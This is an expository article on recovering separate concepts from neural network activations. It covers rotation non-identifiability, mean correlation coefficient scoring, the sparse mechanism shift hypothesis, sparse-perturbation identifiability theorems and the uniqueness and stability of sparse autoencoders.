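# Sparse causal changes as a way to recover separate concepts from neural networks, and when the assumption holds

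## The problem of separating concepts mixed in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called the network's activation for that input at that layer. In a large language model, a network that predicts and writes text, one such vector can contain several thousand numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out which properties of an input these vectors encode, and which of those properties drive the model's behaviour.

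The main obstacle to separating concepts is that each one is usually spread over many activations, and each activation usually responds to many concepts. Some methods from causal representation learning, the study of how to find causal variables in raw data, try to undo this mixing by assuming that moving a network from one behaviour to another requires changing only a few underlying concepts. If so, the correct unmixing of the activations should make the observed changes sparse, meaning that most entries of the difference between two cases are zero.

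### A model that guesses incomes

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) introduces the problem through the example of a language model that reads a short biography and answers whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The model nearly always leans towards "yes" for lawyers and doctors and towards "no" for painters and teachers. For occupations in the middle, such as accountants and lecturers, it is more likely to answer "yes" when the biography reads as a man's. An advantage of this constructed example is that the right answer is known in advance.

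| Occupation | Biography reads as male | Biography reads as female |
|---|---|---|
| High income | "yes" very likely | "yes" very likely |
| Middle income | "yes" fairly likely | "yes" less likely |
| Low income | "yes" unlikely | "yes" unlikely |

The six cells hold four different behaviours, since gender makes no difference in the top and bottom rows. Goyal and colleagues call each group of cells with the same behaviour a behaviour class. Two hidden variables, gender and occupation, explain the whole pattern. A hidden variable that generates the data or mediates the network's behaviour is a factor, and a factor that a person could recognise and name is a concept. Gender and occupation are both factors and concepts, but the mathematics does not guarantee that every factor is a concept.

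To see what mixing does, shrink the activation to two numbers. Score occupation as 1, 0 or −1 for high, middle or low income, score gender as 1 for male and −1 for female, and let the network compute

a₁ = occupation + gender, a₂ = occupation − gender.

A female lawyer and a male painter both get a₁ = 0, so a₁ alone does not determine gender or occupation. Coordinates that each mix several factors, as these do, are entangled. Half the sum of a₁ and a₂ equals occupation, and half their difference equals gender. An encoder is a function that maps activations to new coordinates, called learned coordinates. The learned coordinates are disentangled when each depends on only one factor.

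Finding the encoder is easy given the formulas for a₁ and a₂, or labels for gender and occupation. Goyal and colleagues object to relying on labels because this steers research towards properties that people already know how to annotate, such as tense or pronoun use. Without labels, researchers have only the activations and perhaps the network's behaviour to work from.

### Why a good fit does not settle the matter

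Let z₁ and z₂ be two independent factors, each with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is (Var(z₂) − Var(z₁))/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. So (u₁, u₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂), and a scatter plot of either pair shows the same round cloud.

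Suppose a function g produces a network's activations from two factors, z₁ and z₂. Rotating these factors clockwise by 45 degrees gives another pair, u₁ and u₂. Rotating u₁ and u₂ back and then applying g produces the same activations, so no further data can show which pair is real. The choice matters because the pairs are different factors. Raising z₁ by 1, for example, raises u₁ by about 0.71 and lowers u₂ by the same amount. Any other angle works just as well, so infinitely many pairs fit the activations.

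If a weighted sum of the factors determines the behaviour, then observing the behaviour as well does not help distinguish the factors z₁ and z₂ from the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂. Any weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ is also a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ (for example, z₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2), so a predictor that uses the rotated coordinates can be exactly as accurate as one that uses the factors.

When factors are mixed linearly, the problem of separating them arises because they are Gaussian. Two independent uniform variables, by contrast, fill a square, and a square rotated by 45 degrees stands on its corner, so the rotation is visible in the data. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, non-Gaussian factors can be separated when the mixing is linear. Independent component analysis (ICA) grew out of this result.

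Independence is not enough to recover the original factors when the mixing can be nonlinear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998, with a fuller journal paper in 1999), Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. From any two variables x₁ and x₂, they construct a function that is independent of x₁. For continuous variables, one such function is the percentile of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁, because percentiles are uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁. So x₁ and this percentile are independent components that reproduce the data perfectly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out the absurd consequence that any raw measurement, which in a neural network would include any single neuron, could count as a true factor if independence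 were the only test.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave the modern version. Take two or more independent factors with any continuous distribution. There are infinitely many invertible functions f that leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. The rotation argument explains why, even for variables that are not Gaussian:

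1. Replace each factor by its percentile, and each percentile by the Gaussian value at that percentile. The factors are now independent Gaussians.
2. Rotate them. Their distribution stays the same.
3. Undo step 1, which restores the original distributions.

For two uniform factors between 0 and 1, the point (0.84, 0.50) becomes roughly (1, 0) on the Gaussian scale, then (0.71, −0.71) after the 45-degree turn, and (0.76, 0.24) back on the original scale. The transformed points still fill the square evenly, but each new coordinate mixes both old ones. A method given only the observations cannot distinguish the two descriptions, so its output is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

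The same team also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify well-disentangled models without the true labels. This is what one would expect if many solutions fit the objective equally well and chance determined which one a model learned.

These theorems concern arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours some solutions. To use such structure, a method needs an inductive bias, which is a built-in preference among solutions that fit equally well. Locatello and colleagues stress that the method must prefer a particular kind of solution and that the process behind the data must also be of that kind. A method that prefers sparse solutions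 will return the sparsest one it can find even if the process behind the data is not sparse.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a popular interpretability tool, rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, point out that a preference for few features does not by itself guarantee recovery of the underlying concepts. They instead apply sparsity to the differences between activations.

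### Grades of recovery

Factors are identifiable if ideal data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from differences we have agreed to tolerate. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Suppose g maps factors z to observations, and an encoder f maps observations to learned coordinates. Then f identifies the factors up to a class of transformations if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in that class. A smaller class gives a stronger result.

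| Recovery up to | Formula | What an encoder might return in the income example |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | ẑ = ΠΛz + c | (−3 × occupation + 2, 0.5 × gender) |
| Elementwise distortion | each ẑ is an invertible function of one factor | (occupation cubed, gender) |
| Affine transformation | ẑ = Az + c | (occupation + gender, occupation − 2 × gender + 1) |

Here z is the vector of true factors, ẑ (read "z-hat") is the vector of learned coordinates, and c is a constant offset. The matrix Π reorders the factors, Λ rescales each one separately, and A is any invertible matrix. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) uses the first and last formulas for its guarantees.

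Affine identification rules out many solutions, including all the nonlinear ones of Hyvärinen and Pajunen. It is also enough for prediction, because a linear predictor works equally well on z and on Az + c. But it does not rule out the 45-degree rotation, which is itself an affine transformation. Reading a single coordinate, or changing one to alter a model's behaviour, requires recovery up to permutation and scaling. Joshi and colleagues give two practical reasons in their work on sparse shift autoencoders. Changing an entangled coordinate can have unintended effects on other properties, and a method without identifiability can return different coordinates on each training run.

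Even with the strongest grade, the encoder returns an unlabelled coordinate that tracks gender in unknown units, possibly with the sign reversed. A person still has to look at examples to recognise that the coordinate tracks gender.

### Scoring recovery with the mean correlation coefficient

When experimenters know the true factors, because they generated the data themselves, they usually score an encoder with the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. The appendix to *ICE-BeeM* (2020) describes the procedure: compute the correlation between every factor and every learned coordinate, find the one-to-one matching that makes the average as high as possible, and report that average. Signs do not count, since a flipped coordinate is as good as an upright one. Suppose an encoder for the income example produces these correlations:

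| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| Occupation | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Pairing gender with coordinate 1 and occupation with coordinate 2 gives (0.30 + 0.40)/2 = 0.35. The other pairing gives (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. The MCC is the higher of the two averages, 0.85. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) explains that a score of 1 would mean the encoder has recovered the factors up to permutation and scaling.

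The MCC can be well above 0 even when the learned coordinates mix the two factors as thoroughly as possible. In the 45-degree rotation, it is 0.71, because every factor has a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with every coordinate. R², which is usually reported alongside the MCC, is the share of the factors' variance that a linear fit from the learned coordinates explains. It equals 1 for the same rotation, because it only measures whether an affine map can recover the factors.

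Correlation between factors can also raise the MCC of mixed coordinates. If z₁ and z₂ have equal variance, the coordinates 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ have an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although the coordinates are equally mixed in both cases. *Who Guards the Guardians?*, by Joshi and colleagues, reports this effect in controlled tests, with MCC reaching 0.97 for entangled encoders. The same effect can inflate the score in the income example wherever gender and occupation are correlated in the biographies. The paper also shows that chance matches inflate the MCC when there are many coordinates and few examples. For random coordinates, the score is on the order of √(2 log m / n), with m coordinates and n examples, which is about 0.46 for 32,000 coordinates and 100 examples.

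The true factors are unknown for a real language model, so the learned factors can't be correlated with them. *ICE-BeeM* faces the same problem with real images, and instead computes the MCC between two encoders trained from different random starting points. A high score shows that the two encoders learned similar factors, which is weaker evidence than a match with the true ones.

### Where the idea of sparse change comes from

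The rotation example suggests why sparse changes could help. Changing z₁ alone changes one coordinate in the original axes but two in the rotated axes, so we can distinguish the two by preferring the axes in which fewer coordinates change. It is harder to explain why we should expect changes to be sparse in the true factors.

An early source is the work of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which began with a different kind of sparsity. *The Consciousness Prior* (2017) proposed that the high-level concepts people put into words have sparse dependencies, meaning that each relation among them involves very few variables, as a sentence does. This claim concerns how variables are related at any one time, not how they change.

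Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) turned to changes in the data distribution in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. They assumed that when a distribution shifts, only one or a few of the underlying mechanisms have changed. A mechanism here is the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. For example, a change in the weather makes rain more or less frequent, but people still open umbrellas when it rains. They based this assumption on the idea that agents cause many of the changes in the world and can rarely influence many variables at once.

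They also calculated how much a learner has to re-estimate under each causal direction. If a cause A and an effect B each take 10 values, and only the distribution of A changes, a learner that models A first and then B given A has to re-estimate 9 numbers, while one that models B first and then A given B has to re-estimate all 99. In their simulations, the learner with the correct causal direction adapted faster, and most of its advantage appeared within the first 10 to 20 new examples.

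In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) gave the idea its usual name, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. They proposed that small changes in a distribution tend to affect only some of its causal mechanisms. They derived this from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the processes generating a system's variables are separate modules, so changing one does not change the others.

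One example is a set of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland that record altitude and average temperature. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same in both. If we describe the data by the distribution of altitude and the distribution of temperature given altitude, only the first differs between the countries. If we use the distribution of temperature and the distribution of altitude given temperature, both differ. The choice of variables matters as much as their order. For example, when a finger moves and a cube falls, few causal variables change but many pixels do.

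The hypothesis is only about what usually happens, and it is most convincing for changes that come from a localised action. It is also hard to refute, because sparsity is supposed to appear only in the right variables, so anyone who sees a dense change can blame the variables. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) notes that people similarly coin a new word when a few existing ones cannot explain a change. Revising the variables this way may be a good way to discover concepts, but it makes the hypothesis more useful as a guide for searching than as an established fact. Statisticians use it as such a guide. For example, *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds it in as a prior, a starting assumption that each mechanism has only a small probability of shifting in a new domain.

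### Changed values and changed mechanisms

"Sparse change" can mean two things. In the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, it means a change in a mechanism, which shows up across a whole population. In much of the work on separating factors, it means a change in a factor's value between one case and another. For example, Ahuja and colleagues describe lifting a coffee cup, which moves the cup but nothing else on the desk.

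Neither kind of sparsity implies the other. An Austrian and a Swiss weather station picked at random will almost certainly differ in both altitude and temperature, although only one mechanism differs between the countries. Two Austrian stations at the same altitude may differ in temperature alone, with no change in mechanism. Causal links between factors also mean that intervening on one variable can change several values. For example, moving a station up a mountain intervenes only on altitude, but the temperature drops as well. Ahuja and colleagues deal with such effects by comparing only the moments just before and just after an action, so that a ball pushed to the edge of a table has moved but has not yet fallen.

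In the income example, the value of a factor changes. Turning a lawyer's biography into a painter's, with gender held fixed, changes one factor and flips the model's answer. A mechanism would change if, say, the biographies came from a country where more women practise law. Because of this difference, the older argument gives less support to sparsity here. Bengio expected sparse changes because agents have limited reach, but no agent produced the differences between two strangers' biographies, which probably differ in many ways. A method for language models needs the narrower claim that most of these differences don't affect the behaviour under study, and that among many pairs of inputs on which the model behaves differently, at least some differ in only one of the factors that do.

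## Why sparse changes can single out one set of factors

Suppose we can observe a system before and after changes that each affect a single factor. Ahuja and colleagues proved that an encoder can then recover the factors up to permutation and scaling. Their proof first uses the variety of the changes to rule out nonlinear encoders, and then uses sparsity to undo the linear mixing that remains.

### Constant shifts make the encoder affine

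Each case has a vector z of d factors, which a function g turns into an observation x = g(z). A perturbation adds a fixed vector δ to the factors, so the second observation is g(z + δ). In the paper's main example, g draws a picture of several balls, z holds their positions, and a perturbation is a push that moves the balls by the same amount in every scene. The training data include the pictures before and after each push and which pairs share the same push, but not z, g or δ.

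The encoder f must turn each push into a constant shift of its output, so that f(x after) = f(x before) + δ′, where δ′ is a guess that training adjusts along with the encoder. An encoder that outputs zero for every picture would satisfy this equation if every guess were zero, so Ahuja and colleagues require the guesses to span all d dimensions.

Let a(z) = f(g(z)) be the map from the true factors to the learned coordinates. For a perturbation b and its guess b′, the requirement becomes

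a(z + b) = a(z) + b′ for every z.

An affine map a(z) = Az + c always turns a constant shift b in the factors into a constant shift b′ = Ab in its output. Cubing a factor does not, because moving the factor from 0 to 1 raises the cube by 1, while moving it from 1 to 2 raises the cube by 7.

Differentiating both sides with respect to z shows why only affine maps should pass. The constant b′ disappears, which leaves J(z + b) = J(z), where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of a. So the factors mix in the same way at both ends of every shift. If the mixing is also constant between the two ends, then a has no curvature in the direction b. With d independent directions, a has no curvature at all, so a(z) = Az + c. Since Ab = b′ for every perturbation and the guesses span d dimensions, A must be invertible.

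The weak point is the assumption that the mixing is constant between the two ends. Take a single factor, a shift of 1, and the map a(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz). Adding 1 to z takes the sine through one full cycle, so a(z + 1) = a(z) + 1 exactly, although a is curved. With two factors, the same trick can mix them:

ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.1 sin(2πz₂), ẑ₂ = z₂.

Adding 1 to either factor adds 1 to the matching coordinate and leaves the other coordinate alone, yet ẑ₁ depends on both factors.

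Ahuja and colleagues exclude such maps with a regularity condition that has two parts. First, a must be analytic, meaning that a Taylor series describes it around every point. The second part concerns the points between z and z + b where, by the mean value theorem, the second derivatives account for the change in slope. These points must fill a region of non-zero volume. In the sine example, the slope is the same at z and z + b, so these are points where the second derivative is zero. Such points are isolated, so the condition fails. When the condition holds, the curvature along b is zero throughout a region, and it must then be zero everywhere because it is an analytic function.

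This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, because once the shift equation holds, only maps without curvature along b can satisfy it. More varied shifts would give the same result more transparently. Suppose the data include shifts of both 1 and √2 along each of d independent directions. Then J repeats at two intervals that have no common multiple, so if J is continuous, it must be constant.

The proof also assumes that d is known, that different factor values never produce the same observation, and that the factors are continuous and can take any value, so it does not cover gender in the income example. The factors do not have to be independent, and this first step does not use sparsity. For n balls on a flat surface, 2n independent pushes are enough to recover the positions up to an affine transformation, even if every push moves every ball.

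### One changed factor, one changed coordinate

Now assume that every perturbation is one-sparse, meaning that it changes exactly one factor, and require every guess to be one-sparse as well. Write eⱼ for the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. If a perturbation adds bⱼ to factor j, and the encoder represents this as adding cₖ to coordinate k, then

A(bⱼeⱼ) = cₖeₖ, so Aeⱼ = (cₖ/bⱼ)eₖ.

Aeⱼ is column j of A, so this column has a single non-zero entry, in row k. The same holds for every column. Two columns cannot have their non-zero entries in the same row, because then A would not be invertible. So A has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column, which makes it a permutation with scaling. This is Theorem 1 of Ahuja and colleagues.

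For example, suppose the encoder represents the change (2, 0) as (0, −1) and the change (0, 4) as (12, 0). The first column of A is (0, −1)/2 = (0, −0.5), and the second is (12, 0)/4 = (3, 0). The learned coordinates are therefore ẑ₁ = 3z₂ + c₁ and ẑ₂ = −0.5z₁ + c₂. Each depends on one factor, although the encoder received no information about which factor had changed or by how much.

The theorem also rules out the 45-degree rotation, u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

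| Change in the factors | Same change in rotated coordinates | Coordinates that change |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | 2 instead of 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 instead of 1 |

The rotated encoder turns both perturbations into constant shifts of the right length, so it passes the first step. It fails only because the number of changed coordinates doubles, which happens at any rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees.

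Ahuja and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with 6, 10 and 20 factors. When every case underwent every perturbation, the MCC was 0.99. When each case underwent only one perturbation, chosen at random, the MCC for 20 factors fell to 0.88 for normally distributed factors and 0.82 for uniform ones. On images of two to four balls, the MCC was above 0.97. The data were built to satisfy the assumptions, so these results show that training can find the solution in the theorem, but not whether changes in real systems are sparse. When several factors change at once, recovery is coarser unless the changes overlap in the right way.

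### The choice of coordinates

Whether a change is sparse depends on the coordinates. A change in u₁ alone is sparse in the rotated coordinates, but it changes both z₁ and z₂.

*The Fragility of Sparsity* (Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard, 2023) shows how much the coding of variables can matter in economics. Some regression methods assume that only a few control variables are important. Their estimates change when the controls are recoded in an equivalent way, for example by leaving out a different baseline category, while ordinary least squares estimates stay the same. In a study of abortion and crime, there were about three trillion equivalent ways to drop redundant controls. Among those that Kolesár and colleagues tried, the estimated effect on violent crime ranged from −0.22 to −0.11.

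Whether a change is sparse depends on the coordinates used to describe it, so sparsity can help to choose between coordinates. An economist fixes the coordinates and then assumes sparsity in them, whereas Ahuja and colleagues look for the coordinates in which changes are sparse. Kolesár and colleagues calculated, for three stylised examples, that a randomly chosen coding is very unlikely to be sparse. If something similar is true of neural networks, coordinates that make a large and varied set of changes sparse probably don't do so by chance.

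A small set of changes, however, proves nothing. Any d linearly independent changes are one-sparse in some coordinates, which we can find by inverting the matrix that has the changes as its columns. Suppose the true changes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so that both factors change every time. In the coordinates

v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/2, v₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/2,

these changes become (1, 0) and (0, 1). An encoder trained to find one-sparse changes would return v₁ and v₂, with a perfect fit and both factors mixed in each coordinate.

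Further changes can reveal the error. If z₁ later changes alone, the change (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5) in the new coordinates, which is no longer one-sparse. Ahuja and colleagues propose a test of this kind in their appendix to choose between possible groupings of the factors. They train the encoder on some perturbations and reject it if any held-out perturbation changes too many coordinates.

Even this test fails if z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ are the only things that ever change separately. Every held-out change is then sparse in v₁ and v₂, and the data give no reason to prefer z₁ and z₂. Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" raises a similar problem. It applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. This definition looks contrived if we start from green and blue, but someone who started from grue and its counterpart, "bleen", would find green just as contrived.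 *Green and grue causal variables* extends an earlier proof that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, and examines whether possible interventions or a preference for simplicity could decide between them. The sparse-change argument relies on both, since perturbations act as interventions and the count of changed coordinates measures simplicity.

The theorem's assumption that changes are sparse therefore needs support from outside mathematics. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) traces much of the work in this area, including that of Ahuja and colleagues, to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. How far to trust the recovered factors depends on how plausible that hypothesis is for the changes being studied.

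### Sparse autoencoders and sparse activity

Sparse autoencoders apply sparsity to single activations and do not need pairs of cases. An SAE has a dictionary D, a matrix whose columns are directions in activation space. For each activation x it computes a code s, a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and uses it to rebuild the activation:

s = σ(W(x − b)), x̂ = Ds + b.

The function σ sets most entries to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest entries. Training adjusts W, D and b to make x̂ close to x, and SAEs without a fixed k usually add a penalty for active entries. A feature is a column of D together with its corresponding entry in s. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the word "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of features for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

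Sparse activity and sparse change are different assumptions. If the factors are the positions of balls on a table, every ball has a position in every picture, so the factors are never sparse, but a push may change just one of them. Two texts on unrelated topics may each activate 40 of 4,096 features with none in common, so 80 features differ between them. Sparse activity also requires a natural zero, a value that means the feature is absent, while sparse change doesn't because the offset c cancels when we subtract one case from another.

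SAEs have the advantages that they need only ordinary activations, which are available in almost unlimited numbers, and can look for more features than the activation has dimensions. Many researchers think that language models store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This can work because few concepts are active at a time, so they rarely interfere with one another. Theorem 1 does not cover superposition, because a continuous function that maps d independent factors to fewer than d numbers must give some different combinations of factor values the same activation.

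### Why a good sparse fit can still be wrong

Good reconstruction alone does not identify the true features. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* for very sparse data, in which at most one true feature is usually active. In that case, reconstruction is nearly perfect if the SAE maps each true feature's direction back to itself. When the dictionary has more entries than there are true features, many solutions do this, and some of them contain none of the true features. Tang and colleagues address this by fixing some of the learned features to known directions, which helps but requires information from outside the SAE.

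Limiting the number of active features too tightly can make a wrong solution fit better than the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE that was allowed 11 active features learned the true ones. With only 5 allowed, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE given the true features. This happens because some features tend to occur together. When the limit prevents the SAE from activating both, it reduces its error by tilting one feature's direction towards the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, training moves away from the true features even if it starts from them.

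They conclude that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. To estimate the right number, they suggest using the average similarity between the dictionary's directions, which was lowest at the true number in their artificial data.

Another problem is that a standard SAE assumes each feature is a single direction, but some features, such as a position on a circle, may need several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that if an SAE is limited to using fewer directions at once than such a feature has dimensions, the number of dictionary entries it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. The SAE then splits one feature into many.

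### When a sparse code is unique

Sparse coding theory gives SAEs a separate guarantee that an activation has at most one exact code in a given dictionary if the code must use few enough features. For example, suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations has the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) equals both 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + 1.41d₃. Each code has two active features, so a limit of two allows both. With a limit of one, each activation has at most one code.

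The general condition depends on the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes with at most k active features each. If an activation had two such codes, their difference would be a non-zero code with at most 2k active features that the dictionary maps to zero, so some set of 2k or fewer columns would be linearly dependent. In the example, the spark is 3, which is enough for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

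For typical sizes, the condition is easy to meet in principle. Randomly chosen directions in 768 dimensions have a spark of 769, and 40 active features require only a spark above 80. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025), so it is infeasible in practice for large dictionaries.

This result assumes the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) covers this problem and several others with a single theorem. A transformation of the factors can go undetected only if it meets two conditions. The transformed distribution must still satisfy the assumptions about the factors, and another permitted mixing function must be able to produce the same activations from the transformed factors. With linear mixing and independent Gaussian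 factors of equal variance, the 45-degree rotation meets both conditions. For dictionary learning with a spark greater than 2k, only permutation and scaling do. When k = 1, the reason is the same as in the column proof, since each axis has to map onto an axis.

Squires and Ravikumar add that the usual SAE does not enforce the spark condition, so the guarantee does not cover it, although researchers can check for uniqueness after training. The guarantee also assumes unlimited data in which every combination of k features can occur. With 40 of 4,096 features active, there are about 10⁹⁶ such combinations.

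Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic case for SAEs in *Position*, arguing that training a TopK SAE already pushes it towards the conditions for uniqueness. TopK fixes the number of active features, and training reduces the reconstruction error. If the encoder also recovers every sparse code from the activation the dictionary produces from it, no two sparse codes can produce the same activation, so the spark condition holds. In their test with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time, TopK SAEs recovered the true dictionary with an MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. The test used 50,000 examples, far fewer than the 940,800 in the theorem they rely on, so its worst-case numbers may be too pessimistic.

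Other proofs support this optimism under narrower conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that the best SAE is unique and correct when the true features are extremely sparse, though in general it may shrink or lose some of them. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training algorithm recovers the features of a specified statistical model. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a known dictionary with nearly orthogonal directions, a single layer can usually identify which of n features are active in d dimensions, as long as the average number of active features is at most of the order of d/log n. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that researchers have to check such guarantees separately for each kind of feature and each method.

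### How stable SAEs are in practice

If SAE training has a unique solution, repeating it from a different random start should give the same features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of features were shared between runs for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Song and colleagues reported an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features of TopK SAEs on language-model activations. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one is a share of features and the other is an average similarity, and the SAEs also differed.

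In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) suggest that the instability may do limited harm. They trained 96 SAEs on the same activations of GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing unstable features hardly affected reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

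The unstable features also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional regions of activation space in every run. SAEs from different runs seem to recover the same regions but with different axes, as with the rotated Gaussian factors. So features that recur across runs deserve more trust.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still assign different codes to the same activations, as in the example of (2, 1). It then gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes nearly agree between runs, apart from order and sign. The SAEs must reconstruct activations accurately, the combined set of features active in any two inputs must have nearly orthogonal directions, and the combinations of features must be varied enough that no two features always occur together. Unlike the spark condition, near-orthogonality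 has to hold only for combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can measure it.

Nelson and colleagues changed the standard TopK SAE in three ways. They allowed negative values in the code, because standard dictionaries often waste entries by storing a direction and its near opposite separately. They added a penalty for active directions that are far from orthogonal, and they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its code over several steps. The table shows the agreement between runs on artificial data and on Pythia-160M, a small language model.

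| Version (each adds to the one above) | Artificial data: dictionary similarity | Artificial data: overlap of active features | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: overlap of active features | Pythia: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative values | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Near-orthogonality penalty | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
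| Multistep encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

The full method is almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data. On Pythia, it reconstructs activations best, but its results vary most between runs. This is further evidence that a better fit doesn't necessarily mean a better-determined answer. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining instability mainly to training difficulties.

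### Recovering the probabilities of concepts

SAEs also leave open what the numbers in a code should mean. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive this from the way language models learn. They assume that hidden, discrete concepts such as tense or topic generate both a text and its next token (a word or part of a word). For a model that predicts the next token optimally, they show that the activation is approximately

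f(x) ≈ A · (log-probabilities of the concepts' values, given the text) + b.

This holds under three conditions. The vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens must span the activation space. The text must almost completely determine the concepts. And the probabilities of the concepts must not differ much from one next token to another.

If a text almost certainly has a property, the probability is close to 1, so its logarithm in the formula is close to 0. An ordinary SAE would treat that value as inactive even though the concept is fully present. Liu and colleagues therefore convert the logarithms back into probabilities and require only a few of the probabilities to be large.

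This gives the learned coordinates a clearer meaning than SAE features have, but does not make them unique. The matrix A is unknown, and there may be more concepts than activation dimensions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit the same activations equally well, and that some may capture noise instead of concepts.

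## Choosing how sparse and how varied the changes must be

The theorem for one-sparse changes requires every factor to change on its own at some point, which doesn't happen in many data sets. Other theorems allow k-sparse changes, in which exactly k factors differ, or allow any number of factors to change, but they require more information about the data or recover less. They all require some coverage condition, meaning that the changes must be varied enough to tell every factor apart.

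| What the data contain | What the learner must know | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to one factor at a time | Which cases form a pair, and which pairs share a change | Every factor |
| Changes to separate blocks of factors | The same, plus which changes act on the same block | Every block, with its factors still mixed |
| Changes to overlapping blocks | The same as for separate blocks | Every factor that is the only one two blocks share |
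| Pairs that share an unknown subset of factors | Which cases form a pair | Every factor, if the factors are independent |
| Sparse influence of actions or past states | The actions, or the order of cases in time | Every factor, or a predictable partial separation |

### Separate blocks

A diagonal push on a ball changes both its horizontal and its vertical position. If each push moves only one ball, the factors form blocks of two that never overlap. Ahuja and colleagues proved that an encoder can then separate the balls but may still mix each ball's two positions. For example, it might return their sum and difference.

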